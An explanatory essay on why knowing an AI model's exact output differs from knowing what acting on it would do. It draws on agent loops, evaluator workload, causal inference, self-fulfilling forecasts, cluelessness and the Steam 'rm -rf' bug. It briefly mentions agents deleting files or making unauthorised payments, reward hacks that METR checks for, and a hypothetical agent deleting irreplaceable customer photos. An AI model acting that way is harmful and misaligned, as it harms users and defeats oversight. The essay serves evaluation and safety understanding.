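# Knowing an AI System's Outputs and Knowing What Those Outputs Would Do

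## From a model's text to an event in the world

A language model is a program that takes text and produces more text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models, as do the software agents that now write code, search databases and send messages on people's behalf. Anyone who has a copy of a model and a large enough computer can find out what it will write by running it. Whether it would be a good idea to use that text depends on facts about the world as well as the program. People who work on AI safety disagree about how well humans can judge this once a model is a better planner than they are.

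Here, an *output* is what a model produces for a given input, such as an answer, a program or a plan, before anyone or anything acts on it. A *consequence* is a change in the world that results when a machine runs the output, a person carries it out or a reader believes it. The *evaluator* is the person or system that decides whether an output is good enough to act on or reward.

### How a model produces text

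Software first splits the input into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The model then performs a calculation on those numbers using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed while the model is in use. The calculation produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by giving a token with score *z* a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the "temperature", a setting that whoever runs the model can choose.

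Suppose the text so far is "The soup is too" and only three tokens are in the running: "hot" with a score of 2, "salty" with 1 and "thin" with 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, "hot" rises to 87%. The software can always take the likeliest token, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. A random draw on a computer is usually itself a calculation. A pseudorandom number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. If the next number in the series is 0.71, it falls just beyond the share of "hot" (0 to 0.67) and inside the share of "salty" (0.67 to 0.91). The software adds "salty" to the text and the whole calculation begins again for the next token. The probability of a complete output *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ), given an input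 *x*, is therefore a product with one factor for each token:

P(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

A model produces the same text every time if the weights, input, software, type of chip and seed are all fixed. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) uses this to check outputs. Someone who suspects that a passage in the middle of a long output has been doctored can give an identical copy of the model the input and the tokens before that passage, then compare what it generates with the text they received. The checker does not need to regenerate the whole output, understand the text or even know the language it is in.

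On real hardware, computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the last digit. On an ordinary machine, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give very slightly different answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that such rounding effects can make even greedy decoding give different results from one run to the next. A tiny difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. A different token can then go into the text, and everything after it may change too. On commercial services, the main cause is variation in server load. Willison (2025) relays a finding from the AI company Thinking Machines that this variation changes how many requests the server processes together, which is enough to alter the results.

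A customer who sends the same question twice cannot count on getting the same answer, but someone who controls the machine can. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a test on two separate computers with the same type of chip, NVIDIA's H100. The computers ran 1,000 prompts that included summaries, reasoning problems and coding tasks, and for each run the testers recorded a digital fingerprint of the prompt, the scores and the tokens. Every fingerprint matched across 10,000 runs. Scores from the H100 and another chip, the A100, differed by about 0.0000001.

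### Three routes out of the computer

Text in a computer's memory changes almost nothing until a person or a machine uses it. One way a machine can use it is to run it. For example, when a user asks an assistant to clear Friday afternoon, the model writes a *tool call*, a line of text that gives the name of a function (say, `cancel_event`) and the number of a meeting in a format the surrounding program recognises. The program executes the call, and eight colleagues receive a cancellation. Other code the model writes also takes effect when a machine runs it, whether immediately or a month later on a company's server.

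A person may also act on an output. Suppose a gardener asks a model when to prune a bigleaf hydrangea, reads the answer "early spring" and prunes it in March. The shrub formed most of its flower buds the previous summer, so pruning removes much of the year's bloom, which the gardener discovers in July. Treatment plans and bridge designs also take effect through the people who follow them, and the results can take much longer than four months to appear.

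A model's text can also affect the world simply because a reader believes it. Suppose a couple asks a model whether house prices in their town will fall. The model confidently predicts that they will, so the couple puts off buying for a year. The output contained no instruction, but it changed what the couple expected, and they acted on that expectation.

The routes differ in how much human judgement stands between the text and the effect. The gardener could have looked in a book, but the calendar program checked only that the tool call was well formed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that when a program carries out a model's outputs directly, agents can delete files without telling anyone, leak sensitive information, exploit software flaws or make unauthorised payments. They contrast this with a search engine, which returns documents for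 the user to evaluate. With an agent, the user's role is to authorise actions.

### The agent loop

An *agent*, in this sense, is a model connected to a program that automatically carries out the model's outputs and includes the results in the model's next input. This program is called a *scaffold*. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, keeps a running record called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in which the scaffold is the part that gives the model its tools and manages the interaction.

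Suppose the task is to repair a broken sign-up form on a website. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of available tools. The model emits a command to run the site's tests, and the scaffold runs them and adds the error message to the input. Given this longer input, the model emits a command to open a file, then an edit to the file, then a command to run the tests again. The tests now fail in a new way because the edit has exposed another fault. The loop continues until the model emits a message that the job is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or tokens. METR gives this kind of debugging as its typical example of a task that takes many hours, because each repair brings up new problems that make sense only in light of what came before.

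The loop also makes the model's outputs harder to compute in advance. The weights, the input and the seed determine the text of a single answer, at least on a controlled machine. In a loop, each output after the first depends on what the environment sent back earlier. Computing the tenth output ahead of time therefore requires a copy of the environment or a good prediction of its first nine replies.

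Mistakes move through the loop in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues describe "tool hallucination", in which a model emits a call to a tool that does not exist, calls a real tool with the wrong settings, or misstates what a tool returned. The faulty text becomes part of the next input, and later steps build on it. When several agents share a job, mistakes can arise in more places, since one agent may fail to pass on something that another needs.

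By late 2026, these loops run long enough for much to happen between the instruction and the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's November update that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives OpenAI's figure that 46% of research tasks of two to four hours were completed without human help, so someone still has to determine which runs succeeded.

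### Who evaluates outputs, and when

Developers begin evaluating a model's outputs before the model is on sale. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters read two outputs for the same input and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each output a score *r*, and the usual formula puts the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B at 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), so a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. The reward model can score far more outputs than people could read, and a training algorithm adjusts the original model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually add a penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from where it started. The raters mostly see only the text, not what happened as a result of it.

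For some tasks, a program can rate the model's output by running code against a set of tests or comparing the answer to a sum with the known result. The training algorithm then rewards whatever passes. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review account that credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where automatic checks are available. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear, as with the choice of a new research direction. METR's update included a less well-defined task, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful.

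Once a model is in use, much of the evaluation falls to its users. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, and the user has to approve or refuse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this puts a heavy burden on one person, who has to check the agent's accuracy, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what it might lead to, all while trying to get something done. After enough requests, people stop reading them closely, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents also take shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

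Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising automated systems erodes the skills that supervision needs. The idea comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moment when it fails. They argue that adapting to agents will be harder than adapting to search engines was, because keeping track of a multi-step plan while it is under way takes much more work than judging one returned document. That seems right, but their evidence that skills decline with use of AI agents is weaker, since a good part of it consists of early studies and users' own reports.

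An organisation can have the agent finish a coherent piece of work before showing its changes, so that the reviewer judges them together. It can also require a second person to sign off on anything with serious effects, and use automatic checks for questions that need no judgement, such as whether a payment is above a set limit. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret and override the systems' outputs. Developers also use some reviewers' verdicts in training. If they count a user's quick approval as a sign of success, the model learns from it just as it would from a rater's considered preference.

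METR's procedure shows how much labour evaluation takes even when the tasks suit it. METR mostly picks software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear criteria for success, so that a program can score them. It runs each task six times. It then uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for reward hacks, which are runs that earned the score without doing the work as intended. Several human reviewers go through the runs this flags. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but with breakdowns and repairs to faulty tasks, the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. In follow-up work, METR also scored agents on the overall quality of their work instead of by automatic criteria alone, and the agents' measured performance dropped substantially.

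## Two questions: what it will say and what would follow

METR's reviewers can read every line an agent produced, but they still have to find out whether the agent did the job. Answering "What will the model write?" (the *output question*) requires different information from answering "What would happen if someone used what it wrote?" (the *consequence question*). The difference is easiest to see when both questions are written as formulas.

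### The questions as formulas

The output question asks for *y* in the equation

*y* = *f*(*x*, *s*)

where *x* is the input, *s* is the seed and *f* is the whole calculation that the weights and software define. Anyone who has all of these can compute *y* or, without the seed, the probability of each possible *y*. The world outside the computer comes in only through whatever somebody has put into *x*.

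The consequence question asks for a probability distribution:

P(*w*′ | *w*, do(*y*))

Here *w* is the state of the world when someone uses the output, and *w*′ is a possible later state. To answer, an evaluator has to know the relevant parts of *w* and how they change over time, including how other people will react.

The "do" comes from the statistical study of cause and effect. *External Validity* (2015) defines it for a model in which each equation sets one variable. To represent an intervention, a researcher replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. For a language model, do(*y*) means that someone uses the text *y*, for whatever reason, and the rest of the world works as usual.

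Records of past conversations can mislead anyone who ignores this distinction. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives the example of a garden sprinkler. A passer-by who sees it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but a gardener who has just turned it on can't infer either from the fact that it's running.

Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain consult a model. Of these, 100 are having a heart attack and 900 have strained a muscle. The model writes "call an ambulance" to 90 people in each group, and everyone does as the model advises. Heart attacks kill 10% of the people who call an ambulance and 30% of those who don't, while strained muscles kill nobody. If all 1,000 people were told to call, 10 would die, so the chance of death under do("call an ambulance") is 1%. Under the opposite advice, 30 would die, or 3%. The advice to call therefore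 reduces deaths, but it looks deadly in the records. Of the 180 people told to call, 9 die, so the chance of death *given* that advice is 5%, compared with about 0.4% for the other 820, of whom 3 die.

The records are misleading because the model gave the advice mostly to people who were already in danger. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that predicting the effect of an intervention takes more information than the observed distribution contains, and these records don't show who was having a heart attack.

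Even a complete answer to the consequence question does not settle whether to use the output. The evaluator also needs a value V(*w*′) for each later state. The expected value of using the output is then the average of those values, weighted by probability:

EV(*y*) = Σ P(*w*′ | *w*, do(*y*)) × V(*w*′)

An evaluator who is unsure of the present state has to average over the possibilities for *w* as well.

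### A dose that helps 98 patients in 100

Suppose a clinic asks a model how much of a blood-pressure medicine to prescribe, and the model writes "20 milligrams every morning". The clinic runs the model on its own computer, so it knew the sentence word for word before any patient saw it. The dose helps 98% of the clinic's patients, which the clinic values at +1 each. The other 2% take a second drug that reacts badly with it. They suffer serious harm, which the clinic values at −200 each. For a patient about whom the clinic knows nothing more, the expected value of following the advice is

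0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−200) = 0.98 − 4 = −3.02

If prescribing nothing counts as 0, the clinic should ignore the advice, although it would help 49 patients out of 50.

More computing power does not help. The clinic can run the model a million times with the same seed and get the same sentence. Studying the weights would not help either. They may well contain the general fact that the two drugs interact, since pharmacology textbooks are common in training data, but they do not contain this patient's prescriptions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the process that collects a model's training text to a camera pointed at the world. No one can get information out of the model that could not have come into the camera's view.

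A nurse who opens the patient's record can find out in a minute whether the dose is safe. The dose is worth +1 if the second drug is not on the list and −200 if it is. A clinic that checks every record and prescribes only when the dose is safe gains an average of 0.98 per patient, while a clinic that never checks, and so never prescribes, gains 0. The nurse could instead paste the record into the model's input, and the model might then write something better because someone had looked up a fact about the world.

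The clinic might also ask the model, "Is this dose safe for the patient?" The answer is another output, so the clinic can again compute every word of it, but whether the answer is true still depends on the patient.

Whether the advice is worth following also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the clinic put the harm at −40 instead of −200, the expected value would be 0.98 − 0.80 = +0.18, and the advice would be worth following at the same probabilities. With the harm at −200, it is worth following only if fewer than 1 patient in 201 takes the second drug.

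### Predicting the win without the moves

People can also know roughly what will follow from an output without knowing the output itself. Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Its programmers had good reason to expect it to win, even though they could not have predicted its moves. If they could have worked out those moves in their heads, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the same ones.

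Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that as a program becomes more capable than its observers, they become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final result. The entry names this state of mind after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. An editor turned down Vinge's attempt at a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence, explaining that nobody could write it.

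Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to prediction without a machine's help. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue and a fast enough computer could answer the output question by running the program to find its next move. The spectator lacks the computation to do this, unlike the clinic, which lacked facts about a patient.

The entry on Vingean uncertainty adds a thought experiment. Suppose a spectator has no idea which of 20 legal moves Deep Blue will make and gives each a probability of 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the spectator's probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that the program has found something strong that the spectator missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad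 move.

P(*w*′ | *w*, do(*y*)) has no separate term for the player's identity. Someone who could calculate every continuation from a chess position, and who knew how both sides would play on, would judge a move the same way whoever had made it. People who can't work out a move's consequences use the player's skill as evidence about them. Patients do much the same when they trust a good doctor's prescription.

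That evidence is strong in chess because the rules are fixed, the program's aim is known and thousands of past games show how well it plays. A medical model, by contrast, could have an excellent record and still lack a crucial fact about a patient. The prediction about Deep Blue also covers only who will win, not where the pieces will end up, which is enough in chess because a player's supporters care only about winning. It is disputed whether people can judge a more capable planner's plans in less tidy settings. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, an essay that treats predicting an AI system as one basic problem, suggests that limits on predicting programs may make it insoluble. But Deep Blue's programmers could foresee the result of the game without foreseeing the moves, which is a reason to split the problem up.

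### When the next output depends on the world

The two questions are harder to keep apart when the model is an agent. Its first output still fits the equation, as *y*₁ = *f*(*x*, *s*), but the second also depends on the environment's reply to the first, *o*₁:

*y*₂ = *f*(*x*, *y*₁, *o*₁, *s*)

The reply has the distribution P(*o*₁ | *w*, do(*y*₁)), so predicting the second output means answering a small consequence question first.

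Suppose a company tells an agent to free some space on a server. An engineer with the weights can compute the agent's exact first command, which lists the folders by size. By feeding the model made-up replies, the engineer also finds that it will then delete the largest folder, whatever that is. On nine of the company's ten servers, the largest folder holds old logs. On the tenth, it is called `photos_tmp` and holds the only copies of customers' pictures. If the company picks a server at random, there is a 10% chance that the agent's second command will destroy the pictures. The engineer can't find that probability by studying the weights, because it depends on what is stored on the company's servers.

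The probability of a run of any length is the product of the chances of each output and each reply in it. The model's weights determine the chance of each output given everything before it, and the environment determines the chance of each reply to that output. Predicting a person's reply may take a good deal of knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues point out that what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a model of the writer alone is not enough.

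The weights determine what the agent would write after each possible series of replies. Engineers call such a rule a *policy*. An evaluator can therefore still separate the agent's policy from the world it acts on, but listing the whole policy is seldom practical. Even if each reply could take only ten forms, there would be a billion possible series of nine replies. If the scaffold stops before each command, the user can read the next output in full before anything happens and only has to judge what it would do.

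### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it describes. Suppose a widely trusted model publishes a figure, *q*, for the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If *q* is 20% or less, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If *q* is 80% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 95%. Between those points, the real chance rises in a straight line:

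φ(*q*) = 5% + 1.5 × (*q* − 20%)

A forecast of 30% leads to a real chance of 20%, and a forecast of 70% leads to a real chance of 80%. Both forecasts are wrong, partly because they were published.

An accurate forecast has to satisfy φ(*q*) = *q*. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a *fixed point* if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. The bank has three fixed points, at 5%, 50% and 95%. The middle one is unstable, so forecasts that start near it move away. Suppose the model starts at 54% and each day publishes the real chance that its last forecast produced. The figures rise to 56%, 59%, 63.5%, 70%, 80% and, on the sixth day, 95%. If the model starts at 46%, the figures fall to 5%, also in six days.

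The forecasts of 5% and 95% are equally accurate, but under one the bank almost certainly survives and under the other it almost certainly closes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that a correct forecast does not guarantee a desirable outcome. This matters if developers reward a model for accuracy. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.0475 for both forecasts, so the model gains nothing by choosing the one that keeps the bank open. If a panic made failure 99% likely instead of 95%, a forecast of 99% would have an average penalty of 0.0099, and the scoring would favour the forecast that ruins the bank.

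Oesterheld and colleagues examined whether a better scoring rule could get forecasters to report fixed points. For events with two possible outcomes, they proved that such a rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes, provided the forecast's effect on the event is bounded. With more than two outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this. In their simplified simulations, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability was often more than 5 to 10%.

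The effect of a forecast depends on how people respond, and *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives two formulas for that effect. In the first, the real chance moves towards the forecast *q*: φ(*q*) = *αq* + (1 − *α*)*p*, where *p* is the chance without any forecast and *α* is the strength of the effect. If *p* is 5% and *α* is 0.8, a forecast of 50% raises the real chance of the event to 41%. Unless *α* is 1, the only fixed point (a forecast equal to the chance it produces) is *p*, so this formula cannot describe a bank for which several different forecasts of failure would each be accurate once made.

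The second formula covers cases where a confident forecast makes the result less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems assured. The further the forecast is from 50%, the more the real chance moves towards 50%. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning and a forecaster announces 99%, the chance falls to about 52%. The forecast that would match the resulting chance is about 78%, which is still lower than the 90% chance the candidate would have had without a forecast.

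Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Suppose the regulator rescues the bank whenever the published figure reaches 30%, and a rescue cuts the real chance of failure from 60% to 1%. Any forecast under 30% is then too low, and any forecast of 30% or more is too high. This can happen only because the regulator's response jumps at 30%. If the real chance changed smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast would be a fixed point, meaning it would match the real chance after the regulator responded to it.

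In all these cases, someone with the weights can compute the model's forecast before it goes out, but to tell whether it will come true, they also have to predict what people will do when they read it.

### Acts that take their names from their results

Some philosophers hold that performing an act and bringing about its results are one event, which seems to leave no room to separate an output from its consequences. The classic example comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which refills a house's water supply, which poisons the people inside. Anscombe held that this is "one action with four descriptions, each dependent on wider circumstances" (quoted in Pfeifer 1989, *Actions and Other Events*). Donald Davidson took the same view of someone who flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler.

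Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, disagreed. Pfeifer sets out several of Goldman's arguments. One concerns a man who kills someone by pulling a trigger. If the killing and the pulling of the trigger were the same act, they would have the same effects. But pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, and it sounds wrong to say that the killing did. Another argument concerns the word "by". A person turns on the light by flipping the switch, but does not flip the switch by turning on the light. If the two were the same act, the relation would hold in both directions.

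The division between output and consequence holds on Goldman's view because there are several acts. It also holds on Anscombe's view. A stored text that nobody uses has no consequences, so the text and its results are different things. Using the text and bringing about the result might count as one event, but Anscombe observes, in a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, that someone may know that he is doing a thing under one description and not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to Smith.

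The same is true of a tool call. "The program executed `cancel_event` on meeting 4127" and "the program cancelled the client's last chance to sign" may describe a single event. Someone with the weights and the input can establish the first description in advance. The second also depends on the client's diary, which is one of Anscombe's "wider circumstances" and part of *w* in the formula. Anscombe also asked *when* the man at the pump poisons the household, since he may stop pumping well before anyone drinks. An evaluator has the same problem with timing, because the description that matters most may not yet be true when the evaluator has to decide.

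### Simulating the whole world

If a computer could simulate everything, including the machine running the model, a single calculation would produce both the model's text and the events that followed it. Separating the two questions might then seem pointless.

Answering the two questions would still require different information. The model's text would depend on the weights, the input and the seed. People can copy all three exactly, which is why the two computers in the EigenAI test produced the same output. The events that followed would also depend on the state of the world, which people can measure only with some error.

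AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses pinball to show how small errors grow. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become as large as the bumpers. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom's width, so nobody, however intelligent, can predict its path beyond about 12 bounces. In any system of this kind, better instruments extend predictions only a little. Following the ball for four more bounces would take a measurement 625 times as precise.

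Some things about a pinball machine are predictable, such as that the ball will end up at the bottom. An evaluator needs to predict only the features of the later world that affect how good it is, and these may be easy to foresee even when the details are not. The nurse in the clinic could answer the question that mattered by reading one line of a patient's record. The perfect simulation is a poor guide to what evaluators need, because it requires far more knowledge than most decisions do, and evaluators would still need to find out about the patient.

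If people read the simulation's results and act on them, the simulation has to include those actions too. As with the bank forecast, there may then be several results that would prove accurate if published, or none.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

If "consequences" means everything that will ever happen because of an act, humans can hardly predict them better than machines can. The philosopher James Lenman used this point in 2000 to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) lays out the argument. Many acts affect which people will come to exist, and each of those people affects countless others. The consequences that anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total. If rightness depends on all of them, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly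 in starting the Holocaust. But we *can* tell, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves accepts much of the premise. Someone who stops to help an elderly woman across the road slightly delays both of them, and then the people they meet. A delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping the woman. We cannot expect these effects to cancel out. If each is equally likely to be good or bad, their total behaves like a random walk, whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. After a million steps of size 1, the average distance from zero is about 800. An obvious benefit of 1 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the act will turn out better than the alternative.

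But Greaves argues that we can still make sensible decisions. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which *not* helping does. Someone with no reason to favour either story should give them equal probability, so their contributions to the expected value cancel exactly. In the clinic, a patient who takes a morning tablet may leave home a few seconds later and so change the course of history. This gives no reason for or against the tablet, so the expected value is still −3.02. The drug interaction is different because there is no equally plausible story in which *withholding* the tablet causes the reaction.

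Lenman had already objected that it is a "sophistry" to treat total ignorance of an act's effects like the knowledge that it has none. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, agrees that the two situations differ but denies that they call for different choices. In its view, ignorance should make us anxious and eager for more information, but it does not make the life of a child we could save worth any less. A foreseeable benefit keeps its value however large the unforeseeable effects may be. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) replies to Lenman with a statistical argument that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences and that we have good reason to follow them.

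Greaves thinks a harder problem remains, which she calls *complex cluelessness*. It arises when there are real reasons to expect an act's distant effects to be better than the alternative's and real reasons to expect them to be worse, with no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether that does more good or harm. These arguments are not symmetrical, so giving them equal weight would be arbitrary. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the division between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

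One way to represent complex cluelessness is to let a person hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the clinic cannot say whether 0.2% or 2% of its patients take the second drug. At 0.2%, following the model's advice has an expected value of 0.998 − 0.4, or about +0.6, and at 2% it is −3.02. Greaves considers several rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better on *every* probability in the range, so the clinic may either follow the advice or ignore it. A restrictive rule forbids an act if some alternative is better on *any* of them, so it forbids both options. Greaves also considers a sceptical reply, that rational people settle on precise probabilities and so face no special problem.

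The clinic can find out what would follow by checking the patient's record. No comparable record exists for the effects of bednets on population over the next century, nor would one exist for the effects of a model's plan to reform a country's pension system. Lenman's argument shows that the gap between knowing an act and knowing its results is not unique to AI, and doctors and ministers have always worked with it. But an evaluator judging a model's output can ignore effects on which nobody has any evidence, since these give no reason to choose one output over another. The evaluator should worry about effects that are foreseeable to somebody, such as a pharmacist, an engineer who knows the servers, or perhaps the model itself.

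## What running a piece of code would do

Code is a good test of the distinction because a program is about as exact as text can be. A reviewer can know three separate things about a program: its text, what it computes on a particular machine, and what running it does in the world. Suppose one line of code emails everyone on a customer list. A reviewer who reads the line knows the text. A reviewer who also has the list can work out that the computation will send the same message to 4,000 addresses. Whether the messages win business or lead mail services to block the company depends on the customers and their spam filters.

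### From text to computation

One way to find out what a program computes is to run it and wait. But a program that is still going after an hour might stop in the next minute or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no general method can determine in advance, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This task is known as the *halting problem*.

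The proof supposes that there is a program, H, that always gives the right answer. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program as its input and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. If the answer is yes, D loops forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H's answer is that it stops, and stops if H's answer is that it loops forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

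Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. He proved that, for any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which anyone can check with a search.

Rice's theorem holds because a checker that could always decide whether a program will ever delete a file could also be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible. To find out whether some program P stops, an engineer could write a new program that simulates P, with no access to real files, and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when P stops, so the engineer could run the checker on it to learn whether P stops. The same argument works for other kinds of behaviour.

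Neither theorem prevents people from analysing a particular program. A program with no loops and no parts that call themselves always stops, and a reviewer can trace every path through it. Many loops are just as easy to analyse, such as one that counts down from 100. A real computer has limited memory, so a program running alone on it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. That makes halting decidable in principle, but there can be too many states to check. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

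It can also be hard to predict what a short program will do. A program of only a few lines can search for positive whole numbers with *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ, where *n* is greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. The program never stops, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this, from Pierre de Fermat's note in the 1630s to Andrew Wiles's proof in 1995.

An evaluator can refuse to run programs that are too hard to analyse. A checker that clears a program only when it can prove that the program never deletes a file will reject some harmless programs, including useful ones, but it will never clear one that deletes a file. If a model wrote the code, the evaluator can ask for a simpler version that the checker can clear. Since nobody has to run a program they can't analyse, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* seems too pessimistic about code in suggesting that limits on predicting programs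 might make it impossible to predict AI systems.

### The script that could empty a disk

In January 2015, a Linux user of Steam, Valve's game store and launcher, moved the Steam folder to another drive and left a link in its old location. Steam then crashed. TechRaptor reports that when the user restarted it, Steam reinstalled itself and then deleted every file the user owned, including those on a three-terabyte external drive that held the backups.

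The script that starts Steam contained these two lines, some distance apart:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line finds the Steam folder. `$0` is the name under which someone started the script, for example `/home/ana/Steam/steam.sh`. `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, which leaves `/home/ana/Steam`. `cd` moves to that folder, and if it succeeds, `echo $PWD` prints the folder's full path. The script stores the result in `STEAMROOT`.

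In the second line, `rm` deletes files, `-r` extends the deletion to all subfolders, and `-f` turns off requests for confirmation. On Ana's computer, the line becomes `rm -rf "/home/ana/Steam/"*` and empties the Steam folder. According to bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug*, the line was part of a reset option that cleared Steam's files before a fresh start. A programmer had put the comment "Scary!" above the line.

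If `cd` fails, `echo` never runs, and STEAMROOT is empty. The second line then becomes `rm -rf "/"*`. On Linux, `/` is the top of the whole file system, so the command tries to delete every file on the computer and on every drive attached to it.

`cd` can fail even when the Steam folder is in the right place. If Ana opens a terminal in that folder and types `bash steam.sh`, `$0` is just `steam.sh`. There is no slash to remove, so `cd` tries to enter the script as if it were a folder. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* also traces the fault to how the script handled `$0`.

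A careful reader could tell from the script that it would delete everything if STEAMROOT was empty, and users on Valve's public bug tracker did. But a reader could not tell from the script alone whether STEAMROOT would be empty on a given computer, because that depended on where the folders were and how someone had started the script. Valve had all the code but could not reproduce the fault, according to TechRadar's *Valve investigating Steam bug that could evaporate your entire hard drive*. TechRaptor, however, reports a successful attempt on Fedora 21, a version of Linux. Nobody seems to have established exactly why the variable was empty in the original case.

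A complete list of the deleted files would not show how much harm the script had done. A user can erase only files that they have permission to change, so the script deleted photos but left the operating system intact, as CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files* notes. Someone with copies of their photos at the office lost only the afternoon it took to restore them. The user who first reported the bug had plugged in the backup drive, so the script deleted the copies too.

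A small change would have fixed the script. If the programmer had written `${STEAMROOT:?}` in the second line, the script would have stopped with an error message whenever the variable was empty.

### Timing, other programs and people

The result can also depend on the order in which programs' steps run. Suppose an account holds £100, and two cash machines run the same code: read the balance, check that it covers the withdrawal, pay out, and record the new balance. Two people who share the account each ask for £80. If one machine finishes before the other starts, the second refuses. If both read the balance before either records a new one, both find £100, pay out £80, and record a balance of £20. The code, the account and the requests are the same in both cases. The steps of two ten-step programs can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a test run tries only one.

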